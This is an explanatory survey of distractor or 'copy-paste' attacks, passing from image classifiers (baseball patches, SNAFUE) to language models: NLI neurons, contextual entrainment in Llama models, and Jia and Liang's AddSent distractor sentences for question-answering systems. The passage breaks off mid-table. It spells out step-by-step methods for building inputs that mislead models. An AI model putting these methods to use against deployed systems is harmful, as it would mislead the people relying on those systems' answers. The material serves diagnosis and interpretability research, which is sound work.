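# Distractor text as a copy-paste attack on language models

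## What is a copy-paste attack, and what did it reveal about image classifiers?

In a copy-paste attack, someone pastes one ordinary picture into another to make an image classifier err. An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of categories. Pasting a traffic light into a photograph of a bee, for example, can change the classifier's answer from "bee" to "fly". Because both pictures are ordinary and a person still sees a bee, the mistake is a clue to something the classifier has learned, perhaps a link between round coloured lights and flies.

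Language models, which take text as input and produce text or a label in reply, invite the same experiment. Researchers have added a sentence to a passage before asking a question about it, put one fixed phrase into many different inputs, slipped irrelevant facts into maths problems, and given unrelated sentences to models trained to reason at length. Readable inserted text that has no bearing on the correct answer is a distractor. When a distractor changes a model's answer, the model may have learned a rule that ties certain words to certain answers, or it may have failed for some other reason, and telling these apart is most of the difficulty. The image experiments come first because they supply both the method and a standard of proof. (In text watermarking, the practice of hiding a statistical mark in machine-written text, "copy-paste attack" has an unrelated meaning: *On the Reliability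 of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) uses it for embedding watermarked fragments in a human-written document, which makes the mark harder to detect.)

### Adversarial examples and shortcuts

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model err. In the classic form, the alteration is tiny. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, describe applying "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations" to items from a dataset, which lead the model to give a wrong answer with high confidence. The attacker typically finds the perturbation by optimisation, using a program that repeatedly adjusts the pixel values to make the wrong label more likely. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) had already described the puzzle of why networks that classify new images well misclassify these altered ones, which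 are indistinguishable from regular images.

These perturbations reveal very little about the network. Even when amplified enough to see, they look like noise, and nobody can use them to predict which real photographs the network will misclassify. A copy-paste attack makes a larger change that a person can describe.

The description might reveal a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) starts from the fact that any trained network amounts to a decision rule, and that many different rules can fit the same data. Most conceivable rules fail even on the training pictures, and some fit those but fail on new ones. A shortcut is a rule that works on both the training pictures and new pictures from the same source. It fails only on pictures that differ from these in some systematic way, where the intended rule still works.

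Their toy example used pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A small network learned to classify them, and it also classified new pictures correctly if they had the same layout. When the experimenters moved the shapes, the network did no better than random guessing, because it had learned location and ignored shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original pictures, since the moons were smaller than the stars. Shape, location and pixel count all give the right answer on pictures like these, so testing on such pictures can't show which rule a network has learned.

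Real classifiers behave similarly. A network that recognises cows on grass may miss a cow on a beach, and a network can label an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. A network that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and to predict pneumonia from that hospital's rate of the disease. Geirhos and colleagues also report that BERT, then a widely used language model, could beat chance at choosing the correct line of argument in one dataset by detecting the word "not".

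If a classifier treats grass as evidence of grazing animals, as the empty hillside suggests, then pasting grass into an unrelated picture should push its answer towards a grazing animal. Anyone can test this by cutting and pasting images. Geirhos and colleagues claim only that an attack that changes a prediction without changing the meaning of the input indicates that "something akin to shortcut learning may be occurring".

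### From the baseball to the traffic light

The early copy-paste attacks were a by-product of *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019), which mapped what one classifier, InceptionV1, had learned. The network sorts pictures into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The researchers ran a million of those photographs through it and recorded how strongly the units of a given layer responded at one random spot in each. They then laid the million records out on a plane with similar ones close together, cut the plane into cells, and synthesised a picture for each cell that would produce the cell's average response. The result is a sheet of small icons, each labelled with the class it most supports.

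When the researchers compared the icons for "grey whale" with those for "great white shark", one of the shark icons looked like a baseball. They attributed this to a single detector that responds to both the red stitching on a ball and the shark's white teeth and pink inner mouth. So they pasted a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale. A small baseball changed the top answer to "great white shark", and a larger one changed it to "baseball". They also changed "snorkel" to "scuba diver" by adding an object resembling a steam locomotive, apparently because the locomotive detector also responds to air tanks. Adding noodles to change "frying pan" to "wok" worked less well. They suspected that the training set contained more woks with noodles than frying pans with noodles.

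A single picture is weak evidence, so Carter and colleagues also tested ten patches for these pairs on 1,000 ImageNet pictures of the original class. The patches changed the answer to the intended class in about two pictures out of five, and in about half when the experimenters could choose the best corner and size. The experimenters used a patch of random noise as a control, to check that the pasted object did more than cover up evidence for the original class. They add that many pairs of classes yield no such patch, that they tested only one model, and that patches made by optimisation work far more reliably. Carter (2019), in a Google post also titled *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, writes that the baseball icon may reveal a shortcut and presents the paste as a way to test it. These attacks differ from ordinary trial and error because the experimenters start with a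 hypothesis and use the paste to test it.

An atlas shows what a network associates with a class, but it offers no direct search for objects that would turn a bee, specifically, into a fly. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, built one. They took an image generator, a second network that turns lists of numbers into realistic pictures, and adjusted its internal values until it produced a patch that fooled the classifier. Because the generator's output tends towards recognisable shapes and textures, the patch shows features a person can describe. In symbols, the program looks for the adjustment δ that minimises the average of

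L(C(A(x, δ, t, l)), y) + R

over source pictures x, distortions t such as blurring or rotation, and positions l. A is the picture with the patch in it, C is the classifier's output, and y is the target class, the wrong answer that the attacker wants. L grows as the classifier's output moves away from y, and R penalises fine-grained patterns of the kind that look like noise. Averaging over pictures, distortions and positions forces the patch to work in general, since it cannot exploit the details of any one photograph.

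For bees and flies, the patches showed coloured circles. The circles themselves might be pushing the classifier towards "fly", or a hidden pattern in the patch might be responsible. Pasting in a photograph of a real object with coloured circles can distinguish these explanations, because the photograph will lack the hidden pattern. In their leading example, Casper and colleagues pasted in a traffic light, and the classifier went from 55% confidence in "bee" to 97% confidence in "fly". They found in the same way that adding a blue object could make the classifier label an Indian elephant as an African one.

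When the researchers visualised the class "fly" alone, they saw little that resembled a traffic light. The circles emerged only from patches optimised on pictures of bees, so the association depends on the combination of the two. It is unclear from this work how common the effect is, because the researchers describe their evaluation as a proof of concept and, for each paste, display the six source pictures out of 50 on which it raised the target confidence most. Finding the attacks also required a person to look at the patches, think of an object and try it.

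### An automated search: SNAFUE

Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) aimed to remove the need for that person in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*. They ran their method, Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings (SNAFUE), against ResNet18, a classifier trained on ImageNet. With envelopes as the source class and cartons as the target, for example, the search runs as follows.

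1. An image generator produces 30 synthetic patches by the 2021 approach, each optimised to make any picture of an envelope come out as "carton" wherever the patch lands. The program keeps the 10 most effective.
2. The program feeds those 10 patches, and 265,457 natural ones, through the classifier and records the activity of the penultimate layer, the last stage before the class scores. This list of numbers is the patch's embedding. Two patches with similar embeddings lead the classifier to similar answers, however different they look to a person.
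3. It weights the numbers. Where the synthetic patches vary widely, the entry gets little weight: one minus the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean), or zero if that coefficient exceeds one. The more successful synthetic patches also count for more.
4. It compares every natural patch with every synthetic one by cosine similarity, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), which is 1 when two embeddings u and v point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. The 300 natural patches closest to any synthetic one go through, except that the program drops any patch for which "carton" is already among the classifier's ten likeliest labels.
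5. It pastes each of the 300 at random positions into 50 photographs of envelopes and keeps the 10 that most raise the classifier's confidence in "carton".

The natural patches come from existing image collections and need no labels. (The parts that the paper lists add up to 245,457, so one of its figures must be wrong.) Pasting every natural patch into 50 photographs would take more than 13 million trials for a single pair of classes, and the shortlist produced by steps 2 to 4 cuts this to 15,000. The program also has to embed the natural patches only once for all pairs. Any number of synthetic patches from 4 to 64 worked about equally well, probably because the patches duplicate one another. A search that starts from ten similar patches can therefore miss other kinds of weakness.

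Casper and colleagues define a patch's success rate as the share of source images that the classifier assigns to the target class with the patch, minus the share it assigns to that class without the patch. If the classifier labeled 3 of 50 envelope images as cartons before the patch was pasted in and 33 after, the success rate would be 60%. The subtraction matters for similar classes, which the classifier sometimes confuses even without a patch.

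They first tried to reproduce the nine successful copy-paste attacks on ImageNet classifiers that they knew of: three from the atlas, three from the 2021 work on feature-level patches, and three from a 2022 paper by Evan Hernandez and colleagues on describing neurons in words. Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas had made similar attacks in 2020, but on a different kind of network. SNAFUE found working patches for all nine, mostly with features like those people had spotted by hand, along with some that nobody had reported.

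The larger trial tested similar classes, pairing each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes with the five that the network most often confused with it. At ten patches for each of the 5,000 pairs, this made 50,000 natural patches, of which 3,451 (6.9%) had a success rate of at least 50%. The best patch reached that rate for 963 of the 5,000 pairs. For all but one pair, at least one patch fooled the classifier on at least one source picture.

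As a control, Casper and colleagues cut patches from the centre of real target-class photographs and screened them at the same ratio. For envelopes and cartons, this means pasting in a piece of a real carton. The figure for these patches was 10.4%, higher than for the attack.

The 6.9% success rate should be judged against this comparison. The patches measured 100 by 100 pixels in 256-by-256 images, about 15% of the area, and even patches showing the target class usually failed to outweigh the object in the rest of the image. Patches showing other things succeeded about two-thirds as often as patches showing the target, which is striking if they really did show other things. Most seem to have, but the filter in step 4 is imperfect. In the attack that made the classifier label a hippopotamus as an Indian elephant, the surviving patches showed African elephants. The control also shows that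 a high success rate alone cannot establish a flaw, so SNAFUE's patches are interesting because of what they depict. For example, "carton" is a somewhat reasonable label for a photograph that contains a piece of carton.

The method nearly failed between dissimilar classes. Casper and colleagues paired ten classes of clothing with ten of traffic-related objects, because pictures of clothing usually include people and the concern was vehicles that fail to detect pedestrians. Just over half of the natural patches worked on at least one source picture, but only one in 1,000 worked on at least half of them. The synthetic patches usually did. Casper and colleagues leave open whether the search missed effective natural patches or whether ordinary objects cannot make a classifier confuse such different classes. A baseline from the 2021 work at least partly supports the second explanation. When they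 pasted real photographs of randomly chosen target classes into other pictures, the mean target confidence was only 0.0024. The network and patch size were different, so the comparison is loose, but if a picture of the target itself has almost no effect, a picture of something else can hardly have a larger one.

### Two sources of error

Casper and colleagues attribute some of the associations that SNAFUE found to dataset bias, meaning that the network learned patterns present in its training photographs. Pasting a cat into a picture of an envelope makes the network classify the envelope as a carton, presumably because people photograph cats sitting in cardboard boxes. Pasting in a young child makes it classify a tandem bicycle as a tricycle.

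Other associations are unlikely to come from objects appearing together in the training photographs. Black and white birds push the answer towards "killer whale", parallel lines towards "spatula", and red or orange cars towards "fiddler crab". The authors suggest, hedging with "presumably", that the network's internal representation has merged things that share a colour scheme or a texture, much as the atlas's detector merged stitching with teeth. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) call this misgeneralisation in a later account of the method, *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. Both kinds of error fit the broad definition of a shortcut, since the network relies on something other than the object, but they would need different repairs. More photographs of cats with envelopes might break the link to cartons, whereas it is not obvious which photographs would break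 the link between cars and crabs. Sorting the errors into these two kinds also rests on plausibility.

It is hard to know how many of an ordinary network's associations a search has missed, because there is no full list to check against. Casper and colleagues therefore tampered with the training data so that a network learned 12 false associations, for example that a picture with a fork in it shows a cicada. They then showed volunteers the images that each of nine search tools produced and asked them to pick the planted feature from eight options. A hundred people judged each tool, and random guessing would have been right 12.5% of the time. SNAFUE was among the best performers, but no tool led people to the right answer more than half the time. Planted associations tend to be unusually strong, so natural ones may be harder to find.

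### Five properties of a diagnostic insertion

These experiments indicate which properties an insertion needs before we can infer much from an error about what the model has learned. The insertion should consist of ordinary content and be answer-preserving, meaning that the correct answer stays the same for a careful human reader. It should be universal, so that one fixed insertion causes errors on many inputs, and targeted, so that the errors go to a particular wrong answer chosen in advance. It should also be based on an association that someone can state in words and test on new examples.

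A copy-paste attack could also work on text. For example, a company might use a language model to sort customers' letters into billing, repairs and delivery. If someone adds the sentence "I am writing this on the train" to a letter about a wrong invoice, the model's answer might change from billing to delivery.

Customers do write sentences like the added one, so the error could occur with real mail. A string of scrambled characters with the same effect would be the textual counterpart of pixel noise. It would prove that the model can fail, but the company would still not know which customer letters to worry about.

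A clerk who read the altered letter would still send it to billing. If the extra sentence had been "My parcel has not come either", delivery would be a defensible answer rather than an error. The same problem arises with images, as when the baseball grew large enough that "baseball" was a fair description, or when SNAFUE returned African elephants in place of Indian ones. Text needs closer checking, because a sentence can change the meaning of everything around it.

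One letter is not enough to show that the train sentence caused the error. The invoice might concern a delivery charge, in which case the model may have been close to answering "delivery" already, and any extra sentence would have changed its answer. Adding the train sentence to several hundred letters about billing and repairs would settle this. The clothing and traffic trial shows why repeated tests matter, since most of its patches fooled the classifier at least once but practically none did so regularly.

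The direction of the errors also helps identify their cause. If the added sentence sent some letters to delivery and others to repairs, a stray remark in the middle of a complaint might simply be disruptive. That explanation is less plausible if nearly all the errors go to delivery, and even less so if the experimenter predicted delivery from the word "train" beforehand.

Finally, the experimenter needs a claim that could turn out false, such as that any mention of a vehicle pushes letters towards delivery. Then "My brother drives a van" should have the same effect and "My brother plays the cello" should not. The traffic light was this kind of test for the bee, since it was new material chosen because the claim about coloured circles implied that it would work. Sometimes the results don't suggest a clear claim. When SNAFUE searched for patches that would make a classifier label one breed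 of dog, the redbone, as another, the vizsla, it returned patches that variously showed brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass, and Casper and colleagues could not tell which of these mattered. The train sentence could be just as hard to explain, since its effect might come from the word "writing" or from the first person.

An insertion that lacks one of these properties can still expose a real weakness, but it leaves more explanations open.

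In their 2022 paper, Casper and colleagues proposed extending their search to language models, to find natural phrases that make the models fail. They listed this as future work and reported no experiment. Methods that search by small adjustments are hard to apply directly to text. An attacker can make a pixel slightly redder and see whether the wrong answer becomes more likely, but can't make a similarly slight change to the word "train". The activations inside a language model do vary continuously, so the proposal is to optimise a synthetic insertion in the hidden layers and use it to find interpretable attacks. A collection of candidate phrases would presumably replace the photographs. Casper and colleagues compare this with two existing approaches: training a second language model by reinforcement learning to write the attacks, which they consider unstable and resource-intensive, and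 relying on people to help find them.

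## Can looking inside a network predict which words will mislead it?

Mu and Andreas (2020) made copy-paste attacks on a text model by hand two years before Casper and colleagues proposed a search for misleading phrases. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, they worked out what individual neurons respond to and used the descriptions to choose what to insert. They applied the same method to an image classifier, which sorts photographs into scenes such as "corridor" and "swimming hole", and to a small network for natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another (the hypothesis).

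### Turning a neuron into a formula

A neuron outputs a number, its activation, for each input. Mu and Andreas first turn a neuron's activations into a binary mask. For the image classifier, they take the neuron's activation at every point of every picture and set the mask to 1 at the points in the top 0.5% and 0 elsewhere. In the NLI network, a neuron has one activation per sentence pair, and the mask is 1 if that activation is above zero.

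They then needed a list of known concepts, each with its own mask. For pictures, they used a collection with every pixel labelled, covering 1,105 scenes, objects, parts and colours. For text, they used the 2,000 most common words and a set of grammatical categories, each marked by whether it occurs in the premise or the hypothesis, plus four concepts for how many words the two sentences share.

A program looks for the concept whose mask best matches the neuron's. It scores each match by intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of cases where both masks are 1 divided by the number where at least one mask is 1. Suppose a neuron fires on 80 sentence pairs, "sleeping" occurs in the hypothesis of 60, and 40 pairs meet both conditions. Then 100 pairs meet at least one condition, and the IoU is 40/100, or 0.4.

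A single concept often describes a neuron poorly, so the program also builds logical formulas with AND, OR and NOT. It extends each of the ten best formulas with another concept, keeps the ten best results and repeats. For one neuron in the image classifier, the best single concept was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula with ten concepts raised the IoU to 0.17 and showed that the neuron responds to sports fields in general, except football fields. The average IoU over all the image neurons rose from 0.059 to 0.099, which still leaves most of their behaviour undescribed.

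These neurons sit just before the output, so each has a fixed weight for every class. If the weight is positive, the neuron raises that class's score when it fires. An attacker can therefore look for a neuron whose formula includes something irrelevant to the class it supports.

One neuron in an image classifier supports the answer "clean room" but also fires for ice and igloos. When Mu and Andreas pasted an igloo into a photograph of a corridor, the classifier's answer changed from "corridor" to "clean room". The attack was fairly reliable across positions and sizes, as long as the igloo wasn't too small. It did not work on other networks trained on the same photographs, so they attributed it to a quirk of this network. Colouring the water blue in a picture of a swimming hole changed the answer to "grotto" in many of the networks, which suggests a bias in the photographs. Comparing networks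 in this way is an easy check on whether an association comes from the training data.

In the NLI network, neuron 39 fires when the hypothesis contains "nobody" (its formula adds three exceptions about the premise, and the IoU is 0.465). Its weights are −0.117 for entailment, −0.053 for neutral and 0.047 for contradiction. If its activation rose from 0 to 10, the entailment score would fall by 1.17 and the contradiction score would rise by 0.47. Because the network exponentiates scores to get probabilities, this shift of 1.64 would multiply the odds of contradiction against entailment by e^1.64, or about five. An added word also affects many other neurons, so the prediction still has to be tested by running the sentence through the network.

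The network correctly labelled the premise "Three women prepare a meal in a kitchen" and the hypothesis "The ladies are cooking" as entailment. When Mu and Andreas changed the hypothesis to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the network labelled the pair as contradiction.

### Why "nobody" points to contradiction

The association probably comes from the way people wrote the training data. The network learned from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which contains 570,000 sentence pairs. Crowd workers read photo captions and wrote three new sentences for each: one that had to be true, one that might be true and one that could not be true. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) show in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that the workers relied on a few simple strategies. To contradict a caption, they often negated it or said that the people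 were asleep, which rules out almost any activity. To write something that might be true, they added a purpose, such as selling bamboo sticks "to help provide for her family". Such patterns, which reveal the label because of how people produced the data, are called annotation artefacts.

Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67% of the SNLI test examples correctly, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. They then retested three NLI models that also read the premises. The best one was right on 93.4% of the examples the classifier had labelled correctly and on 72.7% of the rest. So the artefacts in the hypotheses inflated its score, but it can't have relied on them alone.

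To find the telltale words, they used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a class occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(word, class) = log [ p(word, class) / ( p(word) × p(class) ) ]

In an invented dataset of 30,000 hypotheses, with 10,000 in each class, 300 hypotheses contain "nobody". Of those, 270 are contradictions. The probability that a hypothesis contains "nobody" and is a contradiction is therefore 270/30,000, or 0.009. If the word and the class were unrelated, it would be 0.01 × 1/3, or about 0.0033. The ratio of the two probabilities is 2.7, and the PMI is its natural logarithm, 0.99. A word spread evenly over the classes would have a PMI of 0.

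This measure is unreliable for rare words. A word that occurs three times, always in a contradiction, has a PMI of 1.10 and would rank above "nobody" on almost no evidence. Gururangan and colleagues therefore add 100 to every count. This gives "nobody" 370 contradictions out of 600 and a PMI of 0.62, while the rare word has 103 out of 303 and a PMI of 0.02.

In the real data, the two words with the highest PMI for contradiction were "sleeping" and "nobody", and Mu and Andreas found a neuron for each. This makes their explanation of the error more convincing, but anyone with the 2018 word counts could have guessed that "nobody" would mislead the network. The neuron adds evidence that this particular network uses the pattern, which word counts alone can't show.

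Another neuron responds to "inside", "home" and words similar to "couch" in the hypothesis. When Mu and Andreas added "near a couch" to "5 women sit around a table", the network's answer changed from entailment to contradiction. In the workers' instructions, the sample contradiction was "The pets are sitting on a couch", and Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the sample sentences influenced what the workers wrote.

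### Easily described neurons and accuracy

Mu and Andreas also tested whether networks are more or less accurate when their easily described neurons are active. For each neuron, they measured the network's accuracy on the inputs that made it fire and compared this with the neuron's best IoU. In the image classifier, accuracy tended to be higher for neurons that matched a formula more closely (r = 0.31, where 1 would be a perfect correlation), but in the NLI network it tended to be lower (r = −0.60).

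They attribute this to the different kinds of concepts on the two lists. Beds and bathtubs are good evidence of what room a photograph shows, so a neuron that detects them is useful. But whether one sentence follows from another depends on how the words fit together, and a formula about which words are present can't capture that. If such a formula describes a neuron well, the neuron is probably responding to an artefact.

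That seems right, but it means the result depends partly on which concepts were in the lists. If they had included concepts such as "the hypothesis is more general than the premise", the text correlation might have been positive. Mu and Andreas make the same point and also warn against treating the formulas as proof of what causes a network's decisions.

### Do the text edits count as copy-paste attacks?

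Looking inside a network can predict only loosely which words will mislead it, because the words in these examples change the correct answer. If three women are preparing a meal, the ladies are cooking, but someone else may be cooking too. "Nobody but the ladies are cooking" is therefore neutral, so the network was right to stop answering "entailment" but wrong to switch to "contradiction". The couch sentence has the same problem, since the caption mentions no couch.

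In two further text examples, the network's answer didn't change. In one, Mu and Andreas changed "Two people are sitting in a station" to "Two people are sitting in a pool", so the people were no longer certain to be indoors, but the network still answered "entailment". This error comes from failing to react to a relevant change, whereas a distractor makes a network react to an irrelevant one.

"Nobody" can easily be added without changing the correct answer. For example, "The ladies are cooking, or nobody is" is still true whenever the ladies are cooking. If the network called that sentence a contradiction, the result would be much stronger evidence that "nobody" misleads it. The success rate also matters, but Mu and Andreas built their text examples by hand and don't report one. Work on universal triggers, which add the same words to every SNLI input, does measure how often this kind of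 attack works.

### Copying inside large language models

The 2020 NLI network did one task and had a fixed set of three answers. A large language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) out of many thousands, and researchers have recently examined what an irrelevant sentence does to that prediction. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, gave five models, GPT-2 XL and four versions of Llama, factual prompts such as "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are". Before the question they placed one of the following:

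- a true statement of the same kind ("On the inside, bananas are white")
- a true statement of another kind ("The capital of Canada is Ottawa")
- a single random word ("Promotion")
- a false statement about something else ("On the inside, bananas are green").

In every case the model became more likely to answer with the word it had just read, even if that word was "Promotion". Niu and colleagues call this contextual entrainment. The inserted word's probability often rose 10- to 100-fold, though it usually started between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000. False statements had a larger effect than true ones. The related statements sometimes helped. Llama's top continuations of "In Argentina, people speak the language of" included "love" and "football", until a sentence about Russian made clear that the question was about actual languages.

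Niu and colleagues then looked for the parts of Llama-3.1-8B responsible for the distraction. The model has 1,024 attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. They attached a switch to each head and used gradient descent to find which heads to turn off. The procedure rewarded a wider gap between the scores of the correct word and the distracting word, and penalised every head removed. For questions about capital cities, it selected 36 heads.

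On capital-city questions that the procedure had not used, the added sentence raised the distracting word's average score from 8.75 to 12.99, and its average rank among possible next tokens from about 1,757th to 38th. With the 36 heads turned off, the same sentence raised the score only from 7.87 to 8.01. Turning the heads off lowered accuracy on simple tasks such as spelling correction and translation by no more than about three percentage points. This is much better evidence of a cause than a neuron's formula, because removing the heads nearly eliminated the effect.

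But the correct capital had an average rank of 1.00 throughout. The distracting city climbed more than 1,700 places without displacing it, so a large change inside the model produced practically no errors. The correct answer's lead was smaller for other relations. For the inside colours of fruit, the lead over the distracting word averaged only 0.97 after the insertion, and some answers presumably changed.

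### One mechanism or many?

Niu and colleagues found a different set of 30 to 110 heads for each kind of question and concluded that the heads are specific to the relation. If so, predicting or preventing distraction would require repeating the search for every relation. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, dispute that conclusion. They used prompts like "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", covering 19 relations, and searched for 80 heads at a time in the same Llama model. They kept only the cases, about three-quarters of the total, in which the model favoured the right answer beforehand and the added sentence cut that answer's lead by at least 0.5.

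Zheng and Shi measure the share of the lost lead that returns when the heads are turned off. Heads chosen on a mixture of all the relations scored 1.46 and heads chosen for the exact relation scored 1.40, while random heads scored around zero or less. Of the 80 heads from the mixture, 75 also appeared in the search for at least one single relation. Heads chosen for one relation still worked best on that relation, so Zheng and Shi conclude that there is a shared core of heads with specialised additions. Two other models of about the same size gave similar results.

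A score above 1 means that the model favoured the right answer more strongly than it did without the distractor. The same happened in the capital-city experiment, where the lead was 10.76 without the added sentence and 13.20 with the sentence present and the heads turned off. The search rewards any increase in the lead, so it may select heads that do more than copy.

Shared heads would explain why even a random word has an effect, but they are less useful for choosing an attack. An attacker can use the "nobody" neuron to identify a specific word and the answer it favours. The copying heads slightly boost nearly any word in the prompt, so knowing about them doesn't tell an attacker which words will have a large enough effect.

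### Does the copying cause the wrong answers?

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, measured the accuracy of models' full written answers when a distractor came before the question, such as "Paris is part of France" before "Which country is Tokyo in?" Accuracy fell from 79.4% to 44.7% for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has learned only to continue text. It fell only from 79.2% to 73.0% for the instruction-tuned version, which was trained further to follow instructions, and did not fall for the instruction-tuned Mistral model.

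Some of the drop in accuracy may come from how answers were scored rather than from distraction. Liu and Chu scored answers by matching strings, and when they put a model's own earlier answer in front of the question, the accuracy of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B fell from 80.8% to 53.2%. Since that earlier answer was usually correct, it seems unlikely to have misled the model that badly about the facts.

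They also turned off either a set of heads chosen for each relation or a shared set of 2% to 4% of all heads. The table gives averages over six models. Entrainment here is the increase in the inserted sentence's average log-probability per token when it is scored as a reply.

| Heads turned off | Entrainment | Accuracy without added sentence | Accuracy with added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.02 | 77.5% | 60.7% |
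| Random | 2.01 | 73.4% | 58.8% |
| Chosen for each relation | 0.05 | 70.7% | 62.1% |
| Shared | 1.11 | 75.2% | 64.5% |

Removing the heads chosen for each relation eliminated almost all the copying, but accuracy with the added sentence rose by only 1.4 points. We would expect a larger recovery if copying were the main cause of the errors. However, removing the heads also made the models worse at answering plain questions, which hides some of the benefit, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the loss copying explains.

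Some errors can't be copying, because the wrong answer appears nowhere in the prompt. *Stochastic Chameleons* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Llama-3 correctly completes "The original language of A Secret was" with "French", but answers "Japanese" when "Honda Civic, produced by Honda" is placed in front. The model seems to combine the kind of answer the question calls for, a language, with Honda's country, Japan. The researchers could change the answer back to "French" by disabling key attention heads on the pathway that carries the contextual information.

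Cheng and colleagues tested 106 million combinations of a question with an unrelated sentence. For Llama-3, 38.3% of answers changed, but accuracy fell only from 47.2% to 43.1%, so most of the changes must have replaced one wrong answer with another or cancelled each other out. They also examined 500 candidate answers that the added sentence had moved from outside a model's top ten into its top three. Of these, 71% were the right kind of answer and drew on an identifiable feature of the sentence.

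This is closer to the bee and the traffic light than anything in the NLI experiments. The added sentence is ordinary and doesn't change the correct answer, and the explanation can be used to predict the effect of other sentences. Mentioning a Toyota should also produce "Japanese", and mentioning an Italian composer should produce "Italian". Both happened with another title. However, the models were all base models, and in ordinary documents a sentence about Honda does make "Japanese" more likely in the next sentence. The rule could be a shortcut in the sense of Geirhos and colleagues, since it works on normal text but fails when someone joins two unrelated sentences.

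The effect of model size depends on the inserted text. In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured entrainment in a family of base models from 111 million to 13 billion parameters. They fitted the boost to the inserted word with a power law, E(N) = a·N^b, where N is the number of parameters. For random words, b was 0.22, and the boost rose from 0.82 in the smallest model to 1.97 in the largest. For true statements on a related subject, b was −0.13, and the boost fell from 7.06 to 3.90, which was still about twice the boost for random words in the largest model. These models are small by current standards, and extending the curves to today's largest ones would be a guess.

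### Searching for phrases through a model's features

None of this work uses a model's internals to search for new misleading sentences, as SNAFUE did for pictures. Sparse autoencoders would be an obvious tool for this. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. People can often describe these features in words, so the features could replace the single neurons in Mu and Andreas's method.

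A brief search found no work that looks inside a model to find ordinary phrases that mislead it, though some may exist. *Layer-Wise Perturbations via Sparse Autoencoders for Adversarial Text Generation* (2025) comes closest, but it apparently aims to get past safety training. *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* (2025) also looks inside the model, but to reduce distraction. It identifies the attention heads that draw on relevant passages and reports that strengthening their attention to those passages can help.

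Features may also be an unreliable guide. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), changing "bounce" to "estate" in the headline "Google shares bounce up 18 in trading debut" moved one feature from rank 9,715 to rank 9. A search that picked phrases by their features could return many like this, which move a feature a long way without changing the model's answer.

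## Why does one added sentence mislead question-answering systems?

An attacker with a good guess about how a system works can mislead it without inspecting its internals. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) suspected that question-answering systems mostly looked for a sentence sharing words with the question, then picked out a phrase of the right type, such as a name or a date. They wrote sentences that would fool a system working this way and added them to the passages. All 16 published systems they tested did much worse.

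The systems answered questions from the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), which contains 107,785 questions people wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs. Each answer is a span, an unbroken run of words from the paragraph. The F1 score gives partial credit. If the correct answer is "John Elway" and a system answers "Elway", all of its words are correct (precision 1) but it gives only half of the correct answer's words (recall 0.5), so its F1 score is 100 × 2 × 1 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5), or 67. The best system at the time averaged 84.7, and people averaged 91.2.

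A system called BiDAF read a paragraph that names John Elway and correctly identified him as the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. Jia and Liang then added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the end of the paragraph, and BiDAF answered the same question with "Jeff Dean".

### How AddSent builds a distractor

Their main method, AddSent, has four steps. The example question is "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

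1. A program alters the question. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from a dictionary database, and replaces names and numbers with similar ones, using a list that places words close together if people use them in similar contexts. The result is "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
2. It chooses a fake answer of the same type as the real one. Jia and Liang defined 26 types and assigned one fake answer to each. Here the type is a proper noun that the software can't classify further, and the fake answer is "Central Park".
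3. It turns the altered question and the fake answer into a statement, using about 50 hand-written grammatical rules: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowd workers each correct the sentence, and three others discard any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the right answer. The program tries the surviving versions on the system and keeps the one that produces the worst answer.

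The first step ensures that the distractor doesn't change the correct answer. A statement about NBC's foreign distribution doesn't establish who handles ABC's domestic distribution, no matter how many words it shares with the question.

AddOneSent skips the final trial and adds one of the approved sentences at random, so it needs no access to the system. AddAny doesn't require the added text to be grammatical. It starts with ten random common words and revises them one position at a time, trying 20 other common words and every word in the question. At each position it keeps the word that most lowers the system's expected F1 score, which is calculated from the probabilities the system assigns to possible answers. The result is gibberish full of words from the question. A variant, AddCommon, runs the same search using only common words.

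Jia and Liang ran all four methods on two versions each of BiDAF and another system, Match-LSTM.

| Insertion | What the attacker needs from the system | Average F1 over four systems |
|---|---|---|
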